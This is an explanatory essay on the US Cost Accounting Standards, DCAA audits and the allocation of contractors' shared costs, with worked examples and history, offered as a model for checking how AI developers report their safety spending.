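# US Cost Accounting Standards and the auditing of defense contractors' allocated costs, as a model for verifying AI developers' safety spending

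## How the government comes to pay a share of a contractor's costs

The Cost Accounting Standards (the Standards) are binding US rules on how large contractors measure their costs and assign them to government contracts. A small federal body, the Cost Accounting Standards Board (the Board), issued 19 of them during the 1970s. In 2026 the government began to withdraw some and to rely more on ordinary commercial accounting. A separate body, the Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), audits contractors' costs for the Department of Defense. The government often pays a company what a job cost, but a good part of what any large company spends, such as the cost of a factory roof or a payroll office, does not belong to any one job. Both bodies deal with this difficulty.

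Elmer Staats, the Comptroller General and head of Congress's audit office, told Congress in 1970 that shared costs were the largest single class of expense under government contracts. Acquisition Talk's *The never ending challenge of proposing, collecting, and reporting costs consistently* (2019) quotes his testimony.

### Fixed prices and reimbursed costs

Federal agencies buy under two broad kinds of contract. In a fixed-price contract, the parties agree on a price in advance, and it generally doesn't change with the actual cost of the work, so the contractor keeps any savings and absorbs any overrun. In a cost-reimbursement contract, the government reimburses the contractor's actual costs, within agreed limits, and usually adds a fee. Reimbursement suits work that nobody can price sensibly beforehand, such as a first prototype.

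Federal agencies committed about $172 billion to cost-reimbursement contracts in fiscal year 2018, according to *Cost Accounting Standards* (2020), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO is the audit office that Staats once led, and it was called the General Accounting Office until 2004. Current policy is to reduce the amount committed this way. The White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), an executive order of April 30, made fixed-price contracts the default, on the ground that reimbursement gives a contractor little reason to control costs. Contracts of any other kind now need a written justification from the contracting officer, the official who signs and administers the contract. At the Department of Defense, such contracts worth more than $100 million also need the agency head's written approval, unless they are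 for research or pre-production development. On July 1, the council that maintains the federal purchasing rules revised their text on contract types to match the order, the National Law Review reported.

A contractor's costs can affect what the government pays even under a fixed-price contract. Many weapons have only one possible maker, so the contracting officer has no rival bids to compare and negotiates from the company's own estimate of its costs, including shared costs. For this reason, the CAS Board Review Panel's *Future Role of the Cost Accounting Standards Board* (1999), a report by ten experts whom GAO assembled at Congress's request, used the wider term "cost-based contract". The term covers every contract in which estimated or actual costs help determine what the government pays.

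When Congress first considered uniform cost accounting standards, most defense spending went to contracts with negotiated fixed prices. Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program and bought its reactors, said in *Economics of Military Procurement* (1968) that fixed-price contracts of all types made up three-quarters of defense buying. GAO's *Feasibility of Applying Uniform Cost-Accounting Standards To Negotiated Defense Contracts* (1970) found that over 86% of defense procurement was negotiated rather than awarded through formally advertised bids. If both figures are roughly right, at least six of every ten dollars went to contracts that were both fixed-price and negotiated.

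A company that has cost-reimbursement contracts alongside fixed-price contracts or commercial sales can raise its profit, without falsifying an invoice, by choosing a different method of dividing shared costs such as rent and head-office salaries. The total stays the same, but the government pays back the share assigned to cost-reimbursement contracts. The rest comes out of the company's profit, because fixed-price and commercial customers pay the same price however the company divides its costs.

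Negotiated profit can also reward higher costs. When the parties set profit as a percentage of estimated cost, a higher estimate brings a higher profit. In Rickover's example, a contractor with a 10% profit rate earns $10 on a $100 job, but if it learns to do the job for $90, it earns $9 the next time.

### Dividing the shared costs

A *cost objective* is anything whose cost a company measures separately, such as a contract, a product or a research project. A *direct cost* belongs to one final cost objective, such as the wages of a welder who works on one submarine. An *indirect cost* serves several cost objectives, so the company has to divide it among them. The company groups similar indirect costs into a *cost pool* and divides the pool using an *allocation base*, a measure such as labor hours. Each contract bears the same fraction of the pool as its fraction of the base.

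A hypothetical plant has $100 million of overhead in a year. Government work there uses 60% of the direct labor but only 30% of the machine hours, because it is mostly hand assembly, while the commercial lines are automated. The government's share of the overhead is $60 million if the company allocates it in proportion to direct labor, but $30 million if it uses machine hours.

Both bases are defensible, because some overhead costs, such as supervisors, the payroll office and the canteen, grow with the number of people, while others, such as depreciation, electricity and maintenance, grow with the amount of machinery. The choice of base doesn't change the plant, its staff or its output. But if the government reimburses its share and the commercial customers pay market prices, the company is $30 million a year better off with the labor base.

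A careful accountant would split the pool in two. Suppose $40 million of the overhead comes from employing people and $60 million from running machines. The government then owes 60% of the first sum ($24 million) and 30% of the second ($18 million), for a total of $42 million. That is probably fairer than either of the other answers, but the parties can still dispute which costs belong in which pool.

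The general federal rule, in Part 31 of the *FAR Overhaul* (the current text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation), similarly requires contractors to group indirect costs logically and to choose a base that divides each group among jobs according to the benefits they receive. It allows a cruder method if the result would be substantially the same. In the example, the two crude methods differ by a factor of two, so the choice matters. The rule doesn't settle the number, because people can honestly disagree about how much each job benefits.

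A company also has some choice over which costs to treat as direct and which as indirect, and Rickover had good grounds to object to how one shipyard used it. The yard, which he called Shipbuilder Y, often made the lowest bid for merchant ships, but its bids for naval ships were as much as 10 to 20% higher than those of other commercial yards. He sent two of his staff to find out why, and they reported that the yard charged the Navy $8 an hour for work that it billed to commercial customers at $6. They also found that it treated supervisors' salaries and overtime as direct costs on government ships, but put the same kinds of cost on merchant ships into overhead, which all the ships shared.

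Suppose supervisors cost $10 million on each side of the yard and the two sides split overhead evenly. If the yard treats all supervisors' costs the same way, each side pays $10 million. Under the yard's method, the Navy pays for all of its own supervisors plus half of the commercial ones, or $15 million, and the merchant customers pay $5 million. Part 31 now forbids this practice. A contractor may not charge a cost directly to one job if it puts other costs, incurred for the same purpose in like circumstances, into a shared pool.

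What the government finally pays depends on two more terms. A cost is *allocable* to a contract if all or part of it belongs there. Under Part 31, this is so if the company incurred the cost specifically for the contract, if the cost benefits both the contract and other work and can be split between them in reasonable proportion, or if the business as a whole could not run without it. On the third ground, part of the cost of the chief executive's office can be included in the price of a torpedo.

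A cost is *allowable* if the government has agreed that a contractor may charge it. The cost must be reasonable and allocable, fit the contract's terms, and stay within the regulation's limits on particular kinds of expense. It must also follow the Standards where they apply, and otherwise Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP), the US rules for companies' financial statements. Bad debts and souvenirs for customers are not allowable, so the company has to bear those costs itself, even though they may well be part of running the business.

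### Who does what

Four parties share the work. One is the Board, which writes the Standards and takes no part in individual contracts. The law, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§1501 Cost Accounting Standards Board*, places the Board in the Office of Management and Budget, part of the president's executive office, and gives it five voting members. The government's chief procurement policy official chairs it. The Department of Defense and the General Services Administration, a civilian purchasing agency, each have a seat. The other two seats go to an accountant and a current or retired senior employee of a contractor.

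The contractor keeps the books and chooses its own pools and bases within the rules. Larger contractors must describe their choices in a disclosure statement. Part 31 also makes the contractor responsible for keeping records that show it incurred each cost it claims and that the cost belongs to the contract. If an official challenges a cost as unreasonable, the contractor must prove that it is reasonable.

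DCAA's auditors review contractors' disclosure statements and check whether contractors follow both the Standards and their own stated methods. A sister agency, the Defense Contract Management Agency, monitors contractors' performance and business systems day to day.

The contracting officer decides whether the government pays a claimed cost, and the audit report is only advice. The officer may refuse all or part of a badly supported claim, or may side with the contractor. When an auditor finds that a company has overcharged, the government therefore recovers nothing until the officer acts on the finding.

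### How the system came about

According to the CAS Board Review Panel, a 1916 law taxing munitions makers' profits specified which costs counted in calculating those profits, and contracting officers began using it to decide which costs the government would reimburse. Treasury rules followed from 1934, a joint Army and Navy booklet in 1942, and a procurement regulation for all the armed services in 1949. A 1959 expansion of that regulation added more specific rules on allocating costs but still left contractors broad latitude.

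Each military service also audited its own contracts, with little consistency among them. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara ordered a study in 1962, and DCAA opened in January 1965 as the single auditor for the whole department.

The same auditor could reach different conclusions about the same contracts by changing how it assigned costs. Rickover described a set of reactor-component contracts on which the supplier had shown the Navy a 10% profit. GAO concluded that the supplier knew, or should have known, that it would make about 45%. DCAA backed GAO until 1968, when the dispute was already six years old. It then assigned the costs by a different method and, from the same facts, concluded that the supplier should have expected 20 to 27%.

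Rickover drew the same lesson about the older auditors from the case of Shipbuilder Y. The Navy's own auditors found that everything at the yard conformed to "generally accepted accounting principles" (GAAP). GAO then examined the case and in 1962 reported more than $5 million of unjustified payments. The Navy tried to recover about $6.5 million and, four years later, got back about $3 million. Many of Rickover's examples rest on his word alone, and he declined to name the companies, but GAO examined this one independently. The case supports his main complaint that an auditor who has only GAAP to apply may have no grounds to object.

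He took that complaint to the House Banking and Currency Committee in the spring of 1968 and asked Congress to require defense contractors to follow a uniform accounting standard. According to *Uniform Cost Accounting Standards in Negotiated Defense Contracts* (Staats 1968), a speech to a society of accountants, the committee added to a routine bill an order that GAO develop such standards for all negotiated defense contracts above $100,000. It had not invited industry or the accounting profession to comment. The House passed the bill in June. The Senate then heard about a dozen witnesses and received nearly 100 written statements, most of them hostile, and the Senate committee removed the order. Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin won a floor amendment that replaced it with an 18-month study of whether uniform standards were feasible. His amendment was the first version to say "cost" accounting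 standards. Staats suspected that some opponents thought the bill would impose one accounting system on everybody.

Rickover told another committee that November that uniform standards could save at least 5% of the defense procurement budget, more than $2 billion a year. He did not show how he reached the figure, and GAO's study did not test it. GAO had decided at the outset not to examine effects on contract costs and profits. The CAS Board Review Panel later noted that GAO's January 1970 report did not quantify the benefits or costs of standards. The report did list cases of misallocation. Some contractors had charged the same cost twice, once as direct and once as indirect, and others had estimated a job by one accounting method and recorded its costs by another.

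GAO concluded that standards were feasible, but thought contractors' circumstances varied too much for rules to prescribe exactly how to compute every kind of cost. That reservation still shapes the system. The Standards would narrow the choice between labor hours and machine hours but could not always remove it.

Congress created the Cost Accounting Standards Board in August 1970 as part of the legislative branch, with the Comptroller General as chairman. The Board's 19 Standards took effect between 1972 and 1980. Congress then considered the job essentially done and stopped funding the Board, which closed on September 30, 1980. The Standards stayed in force, but nobody clearly had the authority to amend them.

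The Department of Defense took over the Standards, despite objections from industry, GAO and two other agencies. Disputes arose over the meaning of nine of the 19 Standards. In one, the department wanted to let contractors write off equipment faster to encourage investment. GAO replied that this was procurement policy, not cost accounting, and warned that it could cost as much as $2.4 billion. The change would have raised the department's own bill for reasons unrelated to the cost of the work, and the department later dropped it. In 1988 Congress revived the Board within the executive branch, gave it exclusive authority over the Standards, and extended them from defense contracts to federal contracts generally.

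An AI developer that reports its safety spending has to divide shared costs in much the same way, because the same researchers and computer clusters may serve both safety work and commercial products. Safety spending here means the money, staff time and computing that a developer says it devotes to making its systems safe. People who want to check such figures might look to defense contracting because the US government has argued over such divisions there for more than half a century, with real money at stake and a long record of what went wrong.

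## The case for binding allocation rules

Companies prepare financial accounts for investors and lenders, who want to know how the whole business did over a year. They need a reliable total for costs, but a shareholder seldom cares how much of the head-office budget belongs to one submarine contract, whereas the contracting officer does. Defenders of the Standards argue that GAAP lets a company choose how to divide these costs, and that a company paid according to its costs has a reason to choose the division that charges the government most.

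The Senate Banking and Currency Committee concluded in 1970 that negotiated contracts needed accurate cost measurement, both when the parties agreed on a price and during the work, and that financial accounting could not supply it, according to the CAS Board Review Panel's summary of the committee's report. Two years earlier, opponents had told the House committee that GAAP and the armed services' procurement regulation already gave enough guidance.

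GAAP has expanded since then, narrowing the gap that defenders point to. The Board's rules of procedure, *Part 9901* (1991), direct it to make contractors uniform and consistent in measuring costs, assigning them to accounting periods and allocating them to contracts. In *Conformance of Cost Accounting Standards to Generally Accepted Accounting Principles* (2026), the Board found that GAAP now addressed measurement and assignment to periods in terms very similar to those of Standard 407, and it rescinded most of that Standard. It did not list allocation to contracts among the subjects that GAAP now covers similarly. One commenter wanted all of Standard 407 rescinded, including a few rules on spreading the difference between planned and actual costs within a factory department. The Board kept those rules and concluded that full adoption of GAAP would not adequately protect the government.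 This conclusion carries some weight because the law requires the Board to rely on commercial accounting wherever practicable. In 2019 the Board's staff had listed seven Standards as most suitable for conforming to GAAP, and that list included none of the seven Standards explained below.

The original argument for binding rules was also about comparing companies. Witnesses told the House committee that the government struggled to compare competing estimates because each company measured and allocated its costs in its own way. Suppose two companies each expect to spend $10 million on direct labor, $2 million on travel and $6 million on other overhead. One includes travel in overhead and reports an overhead rate of 80% of direct labor. The other charges travel directly to each job and reports 60%. The second looks more efficient, but both would spend $18 million.

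Witnesses also complained that audits were difficult when a contractor changed methods between its proposal and its bills. GAO's 1970 study also found that some contractors had hidden unallowable charges in overhead rates. Others had put wholly or mostly commercial costs into general overhead and charged the government for part of them, or had overspent on their own research and recovered the excess under another name.

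In about 1998, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, restated the defenders' case to the Board. It mainly argued that the Standards are unnecessary when an agency buys at a market price, but that when cost determines the payment, someone has to control how the contractor counts that cost. Negotiated cost-based contracts still totaled $124 billion in fiscal year 1997, including $56 billion at fixed prices. POGO also repeated Rickover's figure of $2 billion a year in overcharges, without new evidence.

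The group distrusted the CAS Board Review Panel, which it thought was dominated by people friendly to the defense industry. Four of the panel's ten members did come from industry. Even so, all ten found that the Standards were still needed, though for fewer companies.

### The same cost, the same treatment

The Standards are in *Part 9904—Cost Accounting Standards* (1992), a part of the federal regulations that the Board has since amended several times. The first two, Standards 401 and 402, date from 1972 and deal with consistency.

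Standard 401 requires a contractor to estimate a contract's cost when bidding using the same practices it later uses to record and report that cost. The practices must match on whether a cost is direct or indirect, which pool it enters, and how the company divides the pool.

The Standard also requires contractors to record costs in enough detail to compare them with their estimates. In one of its illustrations, a contractor estimates engineering labor separately for drafting, production engineering and so on, but records all of it in a single account. This violates the Standard because no one can compare the estimated and actual costs item by item. A contractor may, however, simplify its estimates by using an average wage for a class of factory workers and then record what each worker actually earns, provided that it collects the actual costs by the same classes.

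Like Part 31, Standard 402 requires costs incurred for the same purpose in similar circumstances to be either all direct or all indirect. Its stated aim is to prevent double counting.

Suppose a company spends $2 million a year inspecting goods it makes for the government and $3 million inspecting commercial goods. It charges the $2 million directly to its government contracts and puts the $3 million into overhead, 60% of which the government pays.

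| How the company treats inspection | Direct charge to the government | Government's share through overhead | Government pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government goods direct, commercial goods in overhead | $2.0 million | 60% of $3 million = $1.8 million | $3.8 million |
| All inspection direct | $2.0 million | none | $2.0 million |
| All inspection in overhead | none | 60% of $5 million = $3.0 million | $3.0 million |

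Under the mixed method, the government pays for all of its own inspections and for more than half of everyone else's. Shipbuilder Y charged for its supervisors the same way, which Standard 402 forbids. The Standard allows either of the other methods, but the government pays $1 million more if all inspection costs go into overhead. A company could choose that method to get the larger payment, so the rule saves the government at least $0.8 million here, but not necessarily the full $1.8 million.

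The wording also leaves room for argument about what counts as the same purpose. In one illustration, a contract needs three firefighters on round-the-clock duty beside highly flammable materials, at a plant with a general firefighting force of ten. The company wants to charge the three directly to the contract and also charge it a share of the ten. It may do so only if its disclosed practices show that the two groups serve different purposes and that it always treats them this way. Under the Standard, the contractor's disclosure statement determines whether two costs have the same purpose. A company therefore cannot invent a distinction for one profitable contract, but it may keep a plausible distinction that it described in advance.

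In another illustration, a contractor that allocates planning costs to all contracts in proportion to direct labor bids for a job that will need far more planning than most. The contractor may switch to a different base, such as the number of planning documents, but it has to apply the new base to every contract and amend its disclosure statement. Defenders argue that this lets a company change its method, but not only on the contracts where the change is profitable.

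### Pools and bases

Consistency alone would not settle which allocation base the plant in the previous section should use. The government owed $60 million of the overhead on a labor base and $30 million on a machine-hour base, and a company could apply the labor base to every contract for twenty years and still be consistent. Standard 418 addresses whether the method is a good one.

CAS 418 requires contractors to collect indirect costs in *homogeneous* pools. A pool is homogeneous if all its significant activities have the same or a similar relationship to the contracts and other cost objectives that share the pool. A mixed pool also qualifies if allocating each activity's costs separately would give much the same result. In one illustration, a business keeps machining and assembly overhead in a single pool and has to split it because separate pools would give significantly different charges.

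The plant would probably have to do the same, because splitting its pool gave $42 million, far from either of the cruder answers.

The same test limits what the company in the inspection example could do. If it puts all inspection costs into a general overhead pool, the government pays 60% of them, although its goods account for only 40%. If the $1 million difference is material, inspection needs a separate pool. Allocating that pool by inspection hours would reduce the government's share to about $2 million, assuming an hour costs about the same for either kind of goods.

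Once the pools are right, the contractor has to choose a base for allocating each one. If a pool contains a material amount of the cost of managing or supervising direct labor or the handling of materials, no one can trace how much of the pool each contract uses, so the base must represent the supervised activity. The base is normally direct labor hours or direct labor cost, whichever varies more closely with the pool. Machine hours are appropriate if the pool consists mostly of costs such as depreciation, maintenance and utilities. Units of production are appropriate for a line that makes comparable items, and material cost for a purchasing or warehousing operation.

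For other pools, Standard 418 ranks the possible bases, and a contractor may move down the list only if the better measure is unavailable or impractical:

1. A measure of the resources that each user consumes, such as flight hours for a company aircraft.
2. A measure of the output that each user receives, such as square feet of floor space. If some units cost much more to supply than others, the contractor has to adjust for that, for instance by giving a square foot of office more weight than a square foot of warehouse.
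3. A substitute that varies with the service received. One illustration uses the dollar value of materials issued to divide the costs of handling them.

The allocation base also has to be complete. A machine shop that allocates its overhead in proportion to direct labor cost breaks the rule if it leaves out labor spent on jobs for other departments, because the contracts would then be charged those departments' share of the overhead.

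The ranking rests on a recurring requirement in the Standards that costs follow the "beneficial or causal relationship" between a pool and the work. Benefit and cause can point to different contracts, as when one contract's unusual security requirements cause the company to hire more guards but every other contract in the building benefits from them. GAO's *CASB--Cost Concepts* (1993) asked the Board to clarify, in its statement of objectives and concepts, that cause was the primary basis for allocating costs. GAO also wanted the Board to delete the statement's reference to equity, because the word has several meanings in accounting. The Standards themselves still name both benefit and cause without ranking them, and several still ask for an "equitable" distribution of costs.

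### Head offices, administration and research

Some costs, such as a chief financial officer's salary, are so remote from any contract that nobody can measure who benefits from them. The Standards rely more on formulas to allocate these costs.

Standard 403 forbids a company to pool all its headquarters costs and divide them among its segments, the Standards' term for divisions, by a single percentage. It applies to any home office, meaning an office that manages two or more segments. The home office must charge costs directly to segments as far as practical. It groups most of the remaining costs into pools by function and divides each pool on a suitable base, such as machine time for central computing or the number of orders for central purchasing. Only the costs of managing the organization as a whole may stay in a residual pool.

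If the residual pool is large, the company must divide it by a three-factor formula. Each segment's share is the average of its percentages of the company's payroll, revenue, and tangible property and inventory. *9904.403-40 Fundamental requirement*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (eCFR), defines "large" on a sliding scale: 3.35% of the first $100 million of revenue, 0.95% of the next $200 million, 0.30% of the next $2.7 billion and 0.20% of anything above that. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the cutoff is about $27 million.

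Suppose such a company has $40 million of residual costs, and the segment that does its government work has 60% of the payroll, 45% of the revenue and 30% of the property. The formula averages these shares and assigns the segment 45% of the costs, or $18 million. Using payroll alone would have assigned it $24 million, and using property alone $12 million. The formula is valuable because it prevents the company from choosing a different figure, even though nobody can show that $18 million is the true one. A company below the cutoff may use any base that represents the segments' total activity.

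Standard 410 applies to the general and administrative costs of a single business unit, such as the cost of its general manager's office. The unit must put these costs in a separate pool and divide the pool among contracts in proportion to a measure of cost that represents its total activity. It may not divide the pool in proportion to sales, as some contractors did before the Standard took effect. It also may not put costs in the pool that belong elsewhere. In one illustration, a segment's home office charges it for managing manufacturing and engineering, and the segment puts all the charges into its administrative pool, although they belong in manufacturing and engineering overhead.

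The permitted measures can give very different results. Suppose a unit has $30 million of administrative costs. Its government contracts cost $100 million, including $80 million for purchased materials and subcontracts. Its commercial work also costs $100 million, but only $20 million of that is for materials and subcontracts. Allocating the administrative costs by *total cost input*, which counts everything, assigns half of them, or $15 million, to the government contracts. Allocating them by *value-added cost input*, which leaves out materials and subcontracts, assigns a fifth, or $6 million.

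Standard 410 requires the second measure if counting purchases would significantly distort the result and costs other than direct labor are significant measures of activity. Whether there is a distortion depends on how much of the managers' time goes into handling suppliers, and the contractor knows more about that than the government does.

The standards are surprisingly lenient in one borderline case. A business unit uses a scientific computer mainly for research and development but has kept the computer's cost in its administrative pool, although the cost does not meet the definition of an administrative expense. The unit may leave it there unless another allocation base would better measure the computer's relationship to the work.

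Standard 420 covers the cost of preparing bids and of *independent research and development*, which is research that a contractor chooses to do and that no contract or grant pays for. The contractor must account for each research or bid project separately, though it may group small ones, and must charge each project the same direct costs and overhead it would charge a contract in similar circumstances. For example, an engineering department that normally treats typing as overhead may not charge several typists directly to one large proposal. Separate project accounts also make it harder to hide an overspent research budget under another name, as some contractors in GAO's 1970 study had done.

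If a research project benefits only certain segments, its cost goes to those segments. Within a business unit, however, the contractor normally spreads the research pool over all contracts, using the same base as for administrative costs. If a unit makes both missiles and radars, a radar contract can bear part of the cost of research on missile guidance. The parties may agree on a special allocation for a contract that benefits much more or much less from the research than the others. Otherwise, no one has to show how a given contract benefited. The contractor may not move bid costs from one year to another, and may move research costs only where other rules permit it.

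### Costs that the government has refused to pay

Standard 405 requires contractors to identify unallowable costs and exclude them from their bills, claims and proposals. Other rules determine which costs are allowable. The requirement covers costs that a regulation expressly names as unallowable and costs that both sides have agreed to exclude. If a contracting officer rejects a cost in a formal decision, the contractor must also flag that cost and any similar ones wherever they appear in later submissions.

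The rule also covers costs incurred only because of an unallowable cost. If a company official takes business associates on an entertainment trip, the official's travel is unallowable too. The official's salary normally remains allowable, unless such trips are a significant part of the job.

Standard 405 also requires a company to keep unallowable costs in any allocation base that would normally include them. Suppose a unit allocates $10 million of administrative costs in proportion to $100 million of other costs: $60 million for allowable government work, $30 million for commercial work, and $10 million for government work that the contracting officer has disallowed. The rate is 10%, so the allowable government work bears $6 million and the disallowed work bears $1 million. Without the disallowed work in the base, the rate would rise to 11.1% and the allowable work would bear about $6.7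 million. The government would then pay part of the overhead on costs it had refused.

### Which contracts the Standards bind

The Standards apply to individual contracts, so a company can have some contracts that are subject to them and others that are not. Under *full coverage*, a contractor must follow every Standard relevant to its business. Under *modified coverage*, it must follow only Standards 401, 402, 405 and 406. Standard 406 requires a regular accounting year. The CAS Board Review Panel thought other rules made 405 and 406 unnecessary under modified coverage, but both still apply.

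The Cost Accounting Standards Board's *Increase of Monetary Thresholds and Other Matters Related to Cost Accounting Standards* (2026) sets the current thresholds. Negotiated contracts of $35 million or less are exempt, and full coverage begins at $100 million, either in one covered award or in a business unit's total for the previous year. The Standards for dividing cost pools (403, 410, 418 and 420) therefore bind only the largest contractors. Others must still follow the general allocation rules in Part 31. According to the National Law Review, those rules overlap with Standards 402 and 418 but are much less detailed and less burdensome.

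Most of the other exemptions follow POGO's principle that the Standards matter where cost sets the price. They cover sealed bids, commercial products and services, prices set by law, and firm-fixed-price contracts that a company wins in adequate competition without submitting certified cost data. Small businesses and foreign governments are exempt whatever the kind of contract. Foreign companies must follow only Standards 401 and 402. An agency head can also waive the Standards for a contract worth up to $100 million.

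Agencies often sign a framework contract with a single company and place orders under it for years. In the same rule, the Board rejected industry groups' request to judge each of these orders separately, which would have exempted small ones. It replied that competition ends once a company wins such a contract, and that the contract can lock the government in to one seller. The Board therefore looks at the ceiling value of the whole contract. Orders under such contracts came to $262 billion in fiscal year 2024, more than a third of all federal contract spending, so the defenders are still right that much government buying takes place without continuing competition.

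### How much choice remains

Defenders concede that the Standards don't produce a single right answer. An interpretation of Standard 401 calls it "neither appropriate nor practical" to prescribe one set of practices for estimating and recording materials, and leaves the amount of detail to procurement officials. Standard 403 lists four bases for allocating the costs of a central personnel office (employees, labor hours, payroll and new hires) and allows others that fit the same principle. Under Standard 418, a contractor may keep an inferior base if the result does not differ materially from what the best base would give.

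The provisions for special allocations also bring back some of the bargaining over individual contracts that common rules were meant to end. These provisions are probably unavoidable, because a formula that suits most contracts will badly misstate the costs of a few.

The Standards have therefore improved consistency within companies more than comparability between them. The two companies that treated travel differently could both comply with Standard 402 today and still report overhead rates of 80% and 60%. But neither may treat travel as a direct cost on one contract and as overhead on the next, or bid on one basis and bill on the other. An auditor can check for this consistency without deciding which method is best.

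Even this depends on knowing when a company has changed its accounting practice. POGO told the Board that, more than 25 years after the first Standards, the government and its contractors still interpreted the definition of such a change differently. It called this "almost inconceivable" and asked for an unambiguous definition.

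## The case for written disclosure and repayment when methods change

An auditor who suspects that a company has changed its accounting needs to know what the company did before. Suppose the plant in the earlier example estimates overhead by machine hours and then bills by labor hours, which doubles the government's share. If nobody wrote the method down, the company can reply that it has always used labor hours and that the estimate was only rough. Defenders of the Standards conclude that an auditor can test consistency only against a method the company described beforehand. They add that a company that later chooses to change its method should bear any resulting cost to the government.

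When the Cost Accounting Standards Board (1996) adopted the current disclosure form, it called adequate disclosure essential for contractors to measure costs the same way in their estimates and in their later accounts. Defenders of written disclosure slightly overstate their case when they claim that it is the only way to establish a company's earlier method. The rules on changes also cover methods that a company has established merely by using them, so an auditor can reconstruct a method from old bids and ledgers. But this is slow, and the company may dispute the result.

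### What a company has to describe

Companies disclose their methods on form CASB DS-1, and universities use a separate form. The company version filled 41 pages of the Code of Federal Regulations (1996). Most answers are a tick or a letter code, with a continuation sheet for anything that needs explaining.

The company uses Part I of the Cost Accounting Standards Board's *Disclosure Statement* to report its type of business, its accounting year and the approximate share of its sales that falls under the Standards. It also explains how it keeps unallowable costs separate, lists any costs it charges to government contracts from records outside its main financial accounts, and describes how it reconciles those records with the accounts.

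Part II of the form covers direct costs. For materials, the company states whether it charges actual, average or preset standard costs, and when it charges them, such as when it places the order or issues the part to a job. For labor, it states whether it charges each worker's actual pay or an average rate. Each company answers using its own definition of a direct cost and its own cost classes, so hired labor may appear as material on one contractor's form and as labor on another's.

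This form would have required Shipbuilder Y to specify how it treated the cost of supervisors. Part III lists 44 kinds of cost, including departmental supervision, overtime premiums, inspection and security guards. The company codes each one as direct, indirect or sometimes either, and names the pool for any indirect cost. If the treatment varies, the company must explain when each applies. It must also describe how it decides whether costs incurred for the same purpose are direct or indirect.

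In Part IV, the company lists every overhead pool, along with the activities and costs in it, its allocation base, and what that base includes. The form lists 16 coded bases, from sales to square feet, and the company must describe any other base in writing. The company also describes its pools for administrative costs and service centers, and how it treats bid costs and independent research and development.

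Part V covers depreciation and which purchases the company charges at once rather than spreading their cost over several years. That choice determines which year's contracts bear the cost. In one example in the Board's *Part 9903—Contract Coverage* (1992), a contractor that has been spreading the cost of items priced between $200 and $400 over several years starts charging them to overhead immediately. Part VI covers vacation, holiday and sick pay.

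Part VII, which covers pensions, retirees' health benefits, insurance and deferred pay, drew the most complaints when the Board revised the form. One commenter answered some of the questions with real data from its own plans and showed that this took significant time. The Board then limited the detailed questions on most kinds of plan to the plans that make up 80% of the relevant cost, with a minimum of three plans. It also explained that a company need only describe the basis for its actuarial assumptions. For instance, a company states how it chooses the interest rate in its pension calculations but does not have to file a new form whenever the rate changes.

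In Part VIII, the head office lists the divisions that report to it and describes how it pools its costs and divides them among those divisions.

The form therefore requires precise answers about methods but not about amounts. An auditor can learn from it that engineering overhead is allocated by labor dollars, but not how large the overhead is or whether employees recorded their time honestly. The Board warned against using the form in place of an audit checklist.

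The printed choices include only practices that comply with the Standards. A company that does something else must describe its practice on a continuation sheet, though doing so is not an admission that the practice is unlawful. The Cost Accounting Standards Board's instructions allow a company to cite its own accounting manual if the manual describes the practice clearly, and they require an authorized person to sign the statement.

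Several commenters warned in the 1990s that the form's many detailed questions would lead to more disputes. They may well have been right, because a company can later depart from each precise answer it gives. But auditors need that precision, and with a vaguer form the parties would probably have argued later about what the company's method had been.

### Adequacy and compliance

The government reviews a disclosure statement for *adequacy* (whether the description is complete) and *compliance* (whether the method is lawful). "We divide overhead by a suitable measure of activity" would fail an adequacy review. "We divide all factory overhead by direct labor hours" could pass one, even at the plant in the earlier example, where the method would probably violate Standard 418.

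Part 9903 requires agencies to decide promptly whether a disclosure statement is adequate, but that decision does not approve the method. Under a standard notice in the government's requests for proposals, disclosing a practice does not make it proper or agreed. The contracting officer may still refuse a cost that the company has treated exactly as disclosed.

This stops a company from disclosing a bad method and later arguing that nobody objected. It is hard on a company that acts in good faith, because it may file a complete statement, follow it and still find out later that it owes money.

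### Who files and who reads the statement

Before the threshold changes of 2026, a business unit had to file a disclosure statement before it received a contract subject to the Standards worth $50 million or more. A company also had to file if it and its divisions had received $50 million of such awards in the previous year. In *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the consulting firm HKA expected the Board to raise the figure to $100 million.

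Each division with a substantial amount of covered work files its own statement. Any head office that allocates costs to such a division files Part VIII. An agency head who finds it impractical to obtain a statement may award the contract without one, but must report the facts to the Board within 30 days.

The contracting officer receives the statement, and the government's auditor receives a copy. If the company gives notice that the statement contains trade secrets and confidential business information, the government may not release it to anyone outside the government. A subcontractor can keep its statement from the prime contractor by sending it directly to the government.

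Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to be specific, but it also prevents investors, competitors and journalists from checking a company against its own description. Any similar statement from AI developers would have the same drawback.

### What counts as a change

POGO's complaint about the definition of a change matters because the definition determines when a company may have to pay. Part 9903 defines a cost accounting practice as a method of measuring a cost, assigning it to a period or allocating it to contracts. Any alteration to such a method is a change, even if no disclosure statement covers it. Exceptions apply to a cost that the company incurs for the first time or stops incurring, and to a cost that was previously too small to matter.

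The regulation's examples distinguish a change in method from a change in amount. A company that raises its pension benefit from $8 to $10 for each year of service increases its costs but keeps the same method. If it adopts a different actuarial method, it has changed its practice. If new technology leads it to expect to use certain machines for seven years instead of ten, it has not changed its practice, because it revised the estimate by the same method.

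Reorganizations are harder to classify. In one example, a company merges two divisions, one that allocates overhead by labor hours and one that uses labor dollars. The merged division uses labor dollars, which is a change for the contracts that used labor hours. In another example, a division's marketing department starts reporting to corporate headquarters. This is not a change, because the parties agree that the department's costs still belong in the division's administrative pool. POGO's complaint was fair on this point, because the marketing example is little help when the parties disagree, which is when they most need a definition.

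### Who pays for a change

The reason for a change determines who bears its cost. A company makes a *required change* to comply with the Standards. For example, a new contract may bring the company under a Standard that did not previously apply, or new kinds of work may make its old allocation base misleading. The parties then adjust the affected contracts fairly, and the government may pay more.

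A company makes a *unilateral change* when it chooses to move from one lawful method to another. It may do so, but the government will not pay any overall increase in cost. Some contract prices can rise only by as much as others fall.

A change counts as unilateral until the contracting officer finds that it is desirable and does not harm the government's interests. It then becomes a *desirable change*, and prices may rise overall. In making this finding, the officer can look beyond the cost to current contracts, and might accept a small increase now in return for a more accurate method.

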